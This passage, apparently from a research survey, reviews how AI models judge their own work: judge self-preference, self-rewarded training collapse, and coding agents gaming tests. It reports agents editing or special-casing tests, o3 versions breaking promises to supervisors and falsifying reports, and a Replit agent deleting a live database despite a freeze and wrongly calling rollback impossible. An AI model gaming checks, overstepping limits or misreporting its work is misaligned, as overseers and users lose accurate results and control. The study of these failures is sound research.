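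A second confound remains, because a poor judge picks the wrong answer often, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They measured how likely the judge was to choose it, then replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference. Their results include these:

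| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, following instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model, which had looked the most biased, was choosing almost at random. The larger Qwen model made better choices overall but did favour its own answers. In the repeat of the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than it chose inferior summaries from other models. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

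The control can fail if the substitute answer is more obviously wrong than the judge's own, although stricter matching gave similar results. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, models also decided which answer was worse. The correction matters less for building a gate than for understanding the psychology of models. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B shows no favouritism but is useless as a judge of its own answers because it accepts the wrong answer half the time.

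Pombal and colleagues tested whether precise criteria remove the bias. They used pass-or-fail items that a program could check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a particular test. For each judge, they divided the rate of false passes on its own outputs by the rate on outputs from unrelated models. This ratio was reliably above 1 for eight of twelve judges on programming problems, but for only two of twelve on instruction-following. GPT-5's ratio on programming problems was about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, so a very large ratio can still mean few false passes. A committee of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

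This design shows that a model can be biased in judging its own work even when the criterion is objective, but it is less suited to showing why. Although the bias reportedly survives controls for difficulty and for the judge's general quality, the two rates still come from different pieces of work. A programmer who overlooks an edge case will probably overlook it again in review, and a model that does the same raises the ratio without favouring its own work.

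In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models released in or shortly before mid-2026 answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked that same answer. Every model favoured its own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Removing the rubric made almost no difference to this bias, and revealing the models' names slightly reduced it.

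Every judge ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality cancel out. The comparison has no correct ranking to check against, because the physicians' review was still incomplete. If a model's standard for a good answer includes mentioning rare side effects, it will write such answers and also reward them, and that standard might be correct. In a loop, the judge and the work are still coupled, because the judge's standard comes from the same model that produced the work.

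The study also shows that a model can favour its own answers when ranking them without being more lenient when scoring them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than outside judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash both ranked and scored its own answers higher than outside judges did. Terra would therefore favour its own drafts when choosing the best of several, but might reject more of them than another judge would when applying a fixed threshold.

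The strongest null result on self-preference comes from older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. All of them favoured model-written text. Model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked model text in general, judges favoured their own text by an extra 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

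The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so a premium that large is unlikely in that setting, but the experiment cannot rule out one of two or three points. It also covers only five models, all from 2024 or earlier, in a task about attractive descriptions rather than correct answers. Žatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the question, through a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

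The null result is therefore compatible with the findings on doctors' questions and code. Two models describing the same kettle from the same facts have little to disagree about, whereas a medical answer or a program contains many judgments that its writer can repeat when grading it. Switching to another developer's judge also wouldn't protect the shop from a preference for model-written text that models have in common. Using a sibling model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 extra points, even though no judge scored its own outputs.

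Warning a model that it may favor its own outputs seems to do little to correct the bias. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested one small model in *Breaking the Mirror* and found that such a warning reversed none of its biased verdicts. Directly adjusting the model's internal activity reversed up to 97% of them, but the same adjustments also overturned 47% to 93% of the verdicts in which the model had rightly chosen its own summary.

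### Developers' use of models in their own evaluations

Developers of leading models have begun to rely on those models to prepare the evidence for release decisions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's tests, disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tools that measure it.

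Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals and had found no evidence of such goals in the model. That lack of evidence carries less weight where it comes from tests the model helped to repair. Even without bad intentions, repairs will tend to bias scores upward if staff and the model look for faults in a test mainly when the score is surprisingly low.

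People still took part in the decision. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which would have triggered stricter safeguards. Tests on short tasks could no longer settle this because the model had exceeded most of their thresholds. The company also asked sixteen employees, and none thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon. A critic on the forum LessWrong nevertheless complained, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

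The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* that the AI-generated share of the company's new code had risen from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers review this code. The figures do not measure how independent the review is, since a developer may simply accept the model's assurance that a change works. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers reject changes that a model has already approved.

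## Self-assigned rewards in training

In training, the judging signal changes the model itself, whereas a gate on replies or releases decides what happens to work the model has already produced. A developer without verified answers to train on can let the model supply its own rewards, and a mistake then affects both its later answers and how it scores them.

### One training step

Suppose the shop wants its model to get better at working out refunds. A customer bought a kettle with a list price of €40 in a sale that took 25% off, so the correct refund is €30. The shop uses reinforcement learning with intrinsic rewards, which are rewards computed from the model's own outputs. One training step has three parts:

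1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. Of eight answers, five say €40 because they ignore the discount, two say €30, and one says €10.
2. Software scores the answers without an answer key. Under majority voting, the most common answer gets 1 and the others get 0. Under frequency scoring, each answer gets the share of the eight that agree with it, so €40 gets 0.625. Other methods reward the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its words.
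3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the parameters to make the answers above the average more likely.

The five wrong answers score above the average, so training makes the model more likely to answer €40. Unlike a wrongly approved reply, a wrongly rewarded answer can change how the model handles every discount. It also affects the next vote, because that vote counts the updated model's answers.

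He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how far one round of majority voting can push the model. At most, it multiplies the odds that the model gives the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. A real step goes only part of the way. When a judge approved a reply, the approval multiplied the odds that the reply was correct. Here it multiplies the odds that the model will give the answer again, whether or not it is correct. If each round doubles those odds, the refund question develops like this:

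| | Model says €40 | Model says €30 (correct) | At least one of eight answers is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62.5% | 25% | 90% |
| After one round | 77% | 15% | 74% |
| After two rounds | 87% | 9% | 52% |

Once all eight answers agree, every reward equals the average and the update is zero, so voting can't correct the error. An answer key wouldn't help either, because it would give all eight answers a reward of 0. The developer would have to go back to an earlier version of the model, train on a written solution, or wait for the model to produce €30 by chance.

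### Three measures of reward bias

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure what goes wrong in this kind of training. For each of *G* answers, let *r* be the reward used in training, *v* the reward based on an answer key, and *s* the reward if only the model's own answers counted.

Reward noise is the average distance between the reward used and the correct one:

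noise = (1/*G*) Σ |*r* − *v*|

For the refund question, the rewards are:

| Answer | Number of answers | Correct reward | Majority reward | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| €30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| €10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Majority voting gets seven of the eight rewards completely wrong, so its noise is 7/8, or 0.875. Frequency scoring's noise is (5 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.125)/8, or about 0.59. It does better here because it gives the wrong answer less than full credit. When the majority is right, majority voting has no noise, while frequency scoring still gives some credit to wrong answers.

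Policy-reward coupling measures how closely the reward follows the model's own verdict ("policy" is the usual term for the model in training):

coupling = 1 − (1/*G*) Σ |*r* − *s*|

A model that trains only on its own votes has *r* = *s* for every answer, so its coupling is 1, the maximum. If a second model's answers changed the majority answer to €30, the rewards for seven of the eight answers would change and coupling would fall to 0.125. The formula measures agreement rather than dependence, so an answer key also gives a coupling of 1 whenever the majority is right, even though the model has no influence on the key. The measure is therefore most informative on questions where the majority is wrong, which Tan and colleagues report separately.

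The last measure compares two kinds of error. Over-reward (FP, for false positive) is the average excess of *r* over *v*, and under-reward (FN, for false negative) is the average shortfall. If *p* is the share of correct answers,

skew = FN/FP − *p*/(1 − *p*)

The second term is what the ratio would be if errors were equally common among correct and wrong answers. A negative skew means a lean towards over-reward. Under majority voting, the refund question has FN = 2/8 and FP = 5/8, a ratio of 0.40. With two correct answers and six wrong ones, the second term is 0.33, so the skew is +0.07. Five of the seven errors are over-rewards, but the skew suggests a slight lean towards under-reward because the vote misjudged both correct answers and only five of the six wrong ones.

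The skew of a single question can therefore mislead. If the same batch also contains a question that the model answers correctly all eight times, the error counts stay the same, but there are now ten correct answers and six wrong ones. The skew over both questions is 0.40 − 1.67, or about −1.27, which is a strong lean towards over-reward.

### Testing each factor separately

In ordinary self-rewarded training, noise, coupling and skew change together. To separate them, Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised from the web, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They started with correct rewards, then used random errors to set the noise, unequal error rates to set the skew, and errors that followed the model's current predictions to set the coupling.

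More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. With the amount of noise held constant, over-reward, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer, did more harm than under-reward, which weakens the push towards a correct one. Higher coupling improved results on questions where the majority was right but strengthened wrong updates where it was wrong. At the same level of noise, errors that depended on the model's own predictions did substantially more harm than errors that did not. This is good evidence that a self-assigned reward is worse than an equally inaccurate reward from an unrelated source.

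The researchers also corrected some of the rewards in a normal majority-voting run. Final accuracy was 57.6% without corrections, 75.4% with 30% of the over-rewards corrected, and 96.0% with all of them corrected. Correcting every under-reward raised it only to 74.8%. This comparison alone does not show that each over-reward is more harmful than each under-reward, because over-rewards can be far more numerous. When a vote goes wrong, the winning answer is at least as common as the correct one. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence on that point.

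Self-rewarded training with majority voting improved average accuracy on these problems from 41.5% to 57.4%, but training on verified answers reached 93.2%. With majority voting, the share of problems on which at least one of sixteen attempts was correct fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. The model became more accurate on average but lost correct answers it used to find occasionally, as in the refund example. A later reward from an answer key would have to build on those rare answers.

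### From early gains to collapse

The first self-rewarding language models gave little sign of this problem. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score each one out of five. They then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The model also became better at judging answers, but it did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. The researchers expected the gains to level off, and two rounds were probably too few to reveal a later decline.

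Majority voting extended the method to mathematics, where final answers are easy to compare. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that a model with seven billion parameters at first improved about as fast as one trained on verified answers. On two sets of problems it also reached about the same peak. On a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward because the model's answers all agree with each other.

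He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of intrinsic reward. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable failed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every added word lowers that probability, while rewarding certainty about each next word produced repetitive text. The researchers also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and replaced one right answer with a wrong one.

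Shafayat and colleagues changed the method by using the original model's majority votes as fixed labels throughout training. These labels contained the original model's mistakes but did not change as the model did. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy. In this setting, wrong labels alone therefore did not cause the collapse, which required feedback from rewards that changed with the model.

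Holding back 1% of the problems with verified answers was also enough for the researchers to tell when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the decline.

Not every self-rewarding loop collapses. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed after the same number of steps. When they trained the model on 32 problems where its majority vote was almost always wrong, it grew more confident in those wrong answers, but its scores on other problems improved.

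Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others move the answers to all problems in the same direction, such as a general preference for a certain number. With *N* problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/*N* of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive signal from every problem. While the model is still undecided on many problems, a small chance preference for one answer grows through the shared parameters. A larger training set makes each problem slower to settle and so gives this preference more time to spread. In Ding's model, collapse begins at about

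*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ²*g*)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial chance preference, λ is the strength of the shared influence and *g* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

Ding tested the idea in simulations and on a small neural network that compared sums of digits. When the network's design ruled out a shared preference, no run collapsed, and collapse returned when one was added back. In simulations near the critical size, runs with identical settings could either collapse or not. Chance decided the outcome early, and it did not change afterwards. This is the closest result here to the forum post's claim that early self-approved decisions become fixed. However, it concerns continued training by the same method, and a developer who has saved an earlier version can return to it. Ding did not test pretrained language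 models. For the small network, forecasts based on its initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

A model can also provide its own reward by checking each answer instead of counting votes. On puzzles that ask for a calculation reaching a given number, where checking is much easier than solving, He and colleagues found that the model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, and its puzzle-solving kept improving. But on competition mathematics, Tan and colleagues found that training on the model's own verdicts cut its average score on six benchmarks from 25.7% to 13.4%. The objection that checking is easier than generating therefore holds in training for some tasks, but a developer cannot assume it holds for a new one.

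### Pooling rewards from several models

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose taking rewards from several models during training. In their main experiment, two models each write eight answers to a question, and all sixteen count in the vote. The reward mixes majority voting and frequency scoring, with more weight on the majority when the models agree confidently. When they disagree, the method trains on fewer of the majority's answers and gives more credit to minority answers that may be correct. At the end, the researchers merge the models into one, so running the result takes no more compute than running a single model.

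On the six benchmarks, the merged model averaged 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best self-rewarding alternative and 38.9% for training on verified answers. The paper reports these differences in relative terms, as a 6.2% improvement over the alternative and a 3.6% shortfall from verified training. In percentage points, they are 2.2 and 1.4. Accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew from about 8,000 to about a million samples. On the arithmetic problems, the remedy reached at most 71.5%, compared with 93.2% for verified answers.

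The pooled models are not very independent. Both start as copies of the same model and come to differ only because they train on different questions and sample different answers. At the start, the pooled vote was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the two models were on average. This advantage had grown to 4.9 points when training was 40% complete, then shrank to 2.1 points by the end. It probably shrank partly because both models learn from the same pooled rewards, which push them towards the same answers.

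Both copies also share any misreading the original model had learned. When the pooled majority was wrong, selecting answers by disagreement reduced reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the rewards on those questions were still wrong. Using eight models instead of two under the same computing budget made the vote more diverse but did not improve average accuracy. Models from different developers might differ more, but the evidence on shared errors suggests they would not be fully independent either.

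### Training against a separate grader

With a separate grader, such as software that runs tests on code, the model no longer sets its own reward directly. It may still learn what the grader rewards and pursue that instead of what its developers want. This is hard to detect, because the two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the goals by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows its grader should behave differently in the two cases.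 The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed that others shared it.

The researchers applied this to versions saved during one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

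They also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over fourteen sets of tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. When the documents set users, company leaders or the law against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The study covers a single training run. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early model break fewer promises, possibly because they drew attention to honesty in general.

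The study suggests that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it has learned about its grader, even when it cannot alter that grader. If so, a developer who sees a version from late in training keep its promises in a test has less reason to expect it to keep them where it has learned that the grader rewards something else. The study does not demonstrate a self-confirmation loop, because the grader in this run was separate from the model.

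## Tool-use loops: acting, checking and deciding when to stop

A model can also go wrong within a single task, without any training, because each action changes what it reads before choosing the next. Suppose the shop's software refunds the list price of a discounted kettle instead of the price the customer paid. The shop asks a coding agent to fix this and gives it the program's files and a set of tests. The agent plans a change, edits the code, runs a test, reads the result and judges whether the fault is gone. It then either tries something else or reports success.

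*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard tool-call loop behind such agents, which the refund agent also runs. Before each response, the software around the model, called the harness, sends it the full history of the task. The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool, and that response becomes the final answer.

The model plans and judges its progress only in the text it writes. This procedure has no separate step for either, and it doesn't check whether the task is done.

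The model can therefore influence its verdict on its own work at three points. It selects the evidence, for example by running only the tests for full-price orders. It changes the environment it then observes, and the tools it uses to repair the program may also let it edit a test. It also decides when to stop. If it looks for mistakes when a test fails but stops when one passes, it will tend to miss the mistakes that make its work look good.

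### Rising scores without training

In-context reward hacking occurs when a model repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback and the measured score rises while quality stalls or falls, or while side effects grow. Only the model's context (the text it reads before responding) changes during this process, while its parameters stay the same.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model acted as judge, scoring each essay out of ten and writing comments, and as author, revising the essay in response. After five rounds, human readers scored every version using the same rubric, without seeing the comments or any other version of the same essay.

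With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human readers found that its essays were improving again by the end.

A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as judge did not by itself cause the inflation. The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores differed from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because the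 unequal settings included more text than the setting where both roles saw one round. However, with only 23 essays per setting, the experiment could have missed a small gap.

Side effects can grow even if the score is accurate. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which a model revised tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic. Similarly, a refund agent that revises its replies to please customers might start promising refunds that the policy does not allow.

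### Passing tests without doing the task

An agent's confident tone doesn't affect the result of a test that runs its code, but the agent may still pass the test without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking these instructions.

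On problems from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected value and 54% of those in which they had added a contradictory test. On shorter, self-contained problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, and others special-cased them by writing code that recognises a test and returns the answer it requires.

The researchers also tried changing the loop. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them but not from special-casing them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on solvable problems from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

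Letting agents stop and alert a person had a larger effect on some models. It cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models apparently did much of their cheating because they had no other acceptable way to finish. These rates don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists.

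Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used thirty solvable tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The coding agent Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests was typically about 45 percentage points lower. This gap tended to be larger for larger programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

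The paper calls this gap reward hacking, which fits some of the cases. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. But an honest programmer could also produce a gap by getting each feature right and their combination wrong. Weaker models had larger gaps on SpecBench, whereas more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. This suggests the SpecBench gap partly measures a lack of skill. Whether the gap comes from cheating or lack of skill, the visible tests overstate how well the program works, so the shop would still need tests that the agent hasn't seen.

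*SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited twenty very long software tasks and found attempts to cheat in fifteen of them, but none of the attempts earned a reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task. Gui likewise found that nearly every coding model tested searched for existing answers to hard problems, even after the researcher had removed those answers from the environment. Agents at OpenAI changed evaluation settings in July 2026, according to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

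### Agents that stop making progress

An agent can also continue for a long time without getting anywhere. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this belief trapping in *Beyond Memory*. In their system, the agent keeps an explicit record of what it believes about its surroundings and what it still has to find out or achieve. After each action, the agent updates this record, and a separate call to the same model checks the update against the evidence.

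To detect trapping, the system looks at the last eight steps and computes a health score:

*H* = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

Here *P* is the share of gaps that stay open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the relevant beliefs return to an earlier state. The system calculates *H* separately for things to find out and things to achieve, and uses the lower result. An agent counts as trapped if this result is 0.25 or less. Suppose an agent has one open question throughout the eight steps, so *P* = 1, and its beliefs never return to an earlier state. If seven steps bring no progress, *S* = 0.875 and *H* = 0.125, so the agent counts as trapped. If only four bring no progress, *H* = 0.5, which is above the threshold.

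Trapping took different forms on the four benchmarks. In simulated household tasks, agents most often went in cycles. In administrative and data tasks, and in diagnosing faults in software services, they mostly drifted, meaning that their beliefs changed but they made no progress on the current gap. Drift accounted for about 56% of the trapping in fault diagnosis. In medical diagnosis, 78% of the trapping was static, meaning that the agents' beliefs hardly changed.

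The system then gives the agent instructions that depend on the form of trapping and the kind of gap. In one case, an agent kept searching the logs of a slow inventory service without establishing whether the delay came from the database or the service itself. At step 22, the system detected trapping and told the agent to stop repeating the search and look for evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent found a rise in processor activity and gave the correct diagnosis at step 27.

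With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, these specific instructions worked better on all four benchmarks than a general prompt to recover. Removing trapping detection and recovery lowered the model's accuracy in diagnosing software faults from 38.8% to 34.0%. On this benchmark, the full system uses about five times as many tokens as an agent that just reads its whole history.

More trapping did not always mean lower accuracy. In software fault diagnosis, the system detected trapping in 74% of Kimi-K3's cases and 53% of GLM-5.3's, yet Kimi-K3 was right slightly more often (51.5% against 49.5%). The difference is only two correct diagnoses out of 103, so it is not evidence that trapping helps.

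How the system measures trapping may explain part of the result. Detection starts only after eight steps, so an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis at step six never counts as trapped. In diagnostic tasks, a large enough change in the agent's confidence counts as progress, even if the change is towards the wrong answer. The score therefore identifies agents that have stalled but can miss one that is moving steadily towards a wrong answer. In household and administrative tasks, the model itself judges whether a step made progress, so the detector can repeat the model's errors.

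### A wrong belief about undoing an action

An agent's mistaken belief can be especially harmful if it is about whether an action can be undone. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback, which returns the data to an earlier state, would not work.

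The agent was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The missing documentation could explain the false answer without any intent to deceive, but the public accounts don't establish the cause.

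The deletion could still be reversed, but the agent's answer could have led Lemkin not to try. An operator who asks an agent which of its actions are reversible again relies on the agent's judgment of its own work. The opposite mistake could be worse, because an agent that wrongly judges a database to be restorable has less reason to avoid deleting it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage without relying on the agent's judgment.

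### 123 rounds of robot improvement

When the result of one loop becomes the starting point for the next, a mistaken belief or a faulty test can affect many later attempts. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes such a process, which ran for 123 rounds over several weeks. A simulated robot had to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. Agents built on OpenAI's models wrote the robot's programs, improved skills such as grasping, and installed other models for it to use. An evaluator with access to the true state of the simulation diagnosed each failure, and the robot used a new skill only after it passed a series of tests. People could repair the evaluators, tests and memory, but could not write the robot's code.

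The tests accepted 57 changes, yet the fridge task failed in all 486 completed attempts. On an easier task, putting an object in a sink, the robot succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts. In nine of those 14 successes, an intermediate step had failed. Most of the successes were accidents in which the robot dropped the object and it fell into the sink.

One evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The agents learned to park the robot almost exactly at this limit, with 276 recorded successes between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, but the robot couldn't complete the grasp from there. Although the agents had no control over the evaluator, their work came to depend on its error.

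The gates were too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. One test replayed recorded failures and required a change to fix at least 60% of them. Most problems had only one or two recordings, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected. Another test compared old and new skills in fresh scenes. If the old skill already succeeded in all of them, the test required no improvement, and 22 changes passed although they only matched the old skill in every scene. The results were also noisy. When Wang repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had differed, 16 of the differences did not reappear.

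The memory recorded untried ideas as failures. Agents could request research into a missing ability, but the harness treated 88 proposals containing such requests as code and, when they did not move the robot, stored them as failed attempts. On one problem, an agent later declined fifteen times to make a change, citing a request that nobody had acted on.

The harness also kept the best earlier program for each task, even though no fridge program had ever succeeded. The simulator was deterministic and used the same four scenes per task, so the fridge task and a similar cabinet task produced identical outcomes from round 90 to round 102. These repeated failures gave the agents no new evidence to learn from.

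Even a real improvement could have almost no effect on the whole task. If *p*ⱼ is the probability that step *j* succeeds once the robot reaches it, an improvement of Δ*p*ⱼ raises the chance of completing the task by

(chance of reaching step *j*) × Δ*p*ⱼ × (chance of completing all later steps)

In the later part of the experiment, only 2.7% of fridge attempts passed the first four steps. Suppose a change raised the success rate of step five from 40% to 80%, and the robot then completed the remaining steps half the time. The task's success rate would rise by 0.027 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about half a percentage point. Tests that start from the beginning would rarely reach step five, so they would provide little evidence about the change.

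Wang concludes that the harness limited progress more than the agents did. The best evidence is the one problem the agents solved well, which was finding condiments that started outside the robot's view. At first the evaluator reported the wrong cause of failure, so the agents tried to choose better among the objects the robot could see. Once the evaluator reported that no camera could see the target, they requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a working search skill. The wording of instructions mattered too. After Wang changed one paragraph, an agent went from editing no code in eight attempts to editing it in eleven of twelve, while more reasoning effort made no visible difference.

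This was a single experiment without a control, and Wang changed the models, tasks and harness during it. The robot's vision software was also a problem, because it could find shelves but not reliably identify the top one. A different kind of model identified the top shelf in all four recorded views Wang tried. The agents eventually installed models of this kind, but the robot never used them because nothing in the harness made sure that a skill called them.

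People could still correct errors in the harness, and they made 113 repairs to it, about twice the number of changes the agents got accepted. Several repairs followed an agent's diagnosis. In the robot's code, however, workarounds accumulated. The skill for finding a shelf grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, as the agents responded to new failures by adding rules, never by removing them. This resembles the build-up of dependencies in the forum post's claim, but Wang did not measure how hard the workarounds would be to remove.

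## Memory write-back: how stored errors persist, spread or die out

A mistaken belief usually disappears when a task ends, because the agent starts the next task with a fresh context. Memory write-back lets the belief persist across tasks. For example, the stored kettle refund led the agent to refund the toaster and store that refund as a second precedent. A stored error spreads only if the software retrieves it and the agent follows it, and it loses influence if the software retrieves correct entries instead.

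The entry can be a raw record or an inferred lesson. A record of the kettle case lists the customer's message, the agent's tool calls and the payment. A lesson drawn from it might be to refund late faults in full. Many systems store lessons because they are shorter than records and easier to apply, but to write one, the model has to judge why a case turned out as it did and where else the advice holds. An agent may imitate a wrong refund it finds in an accurate record, but a wrong lesson is itself false and reads like an instruction.

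### Lessons that endorse a mistake

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a Self-Confirmation Trap as a case in which an agent makes an error during a task and then stores a lesson that endorses or excuses it. In the paper's example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the airline doesn't allow, and the payment fails. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

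A stored lesson is a trap only if it repeats a mistake the agent made during the task. An accurate record of the failed payment and the rule behind it would not be a trap, nor would a lesson that introduced a new mistake. To identify a trap, an investigator therefore has to compare the lesson with the trajectory it came from and with the rules in force.

The proposed remedy divides the work among three models. Two each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work. The third compares all four trajectories with the rules and the tools' responses, then proposes up to three lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies. The first two models review every lesson separately, and the system stores a lesson only if both approve, but it doesn't rerun the task to test the lesson.

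Three annotators checked stored lessons from simulated retail service tasks, without knowing which method had produced them:

| How the lessons were produced | Share that endorsed an error |
|---|---|
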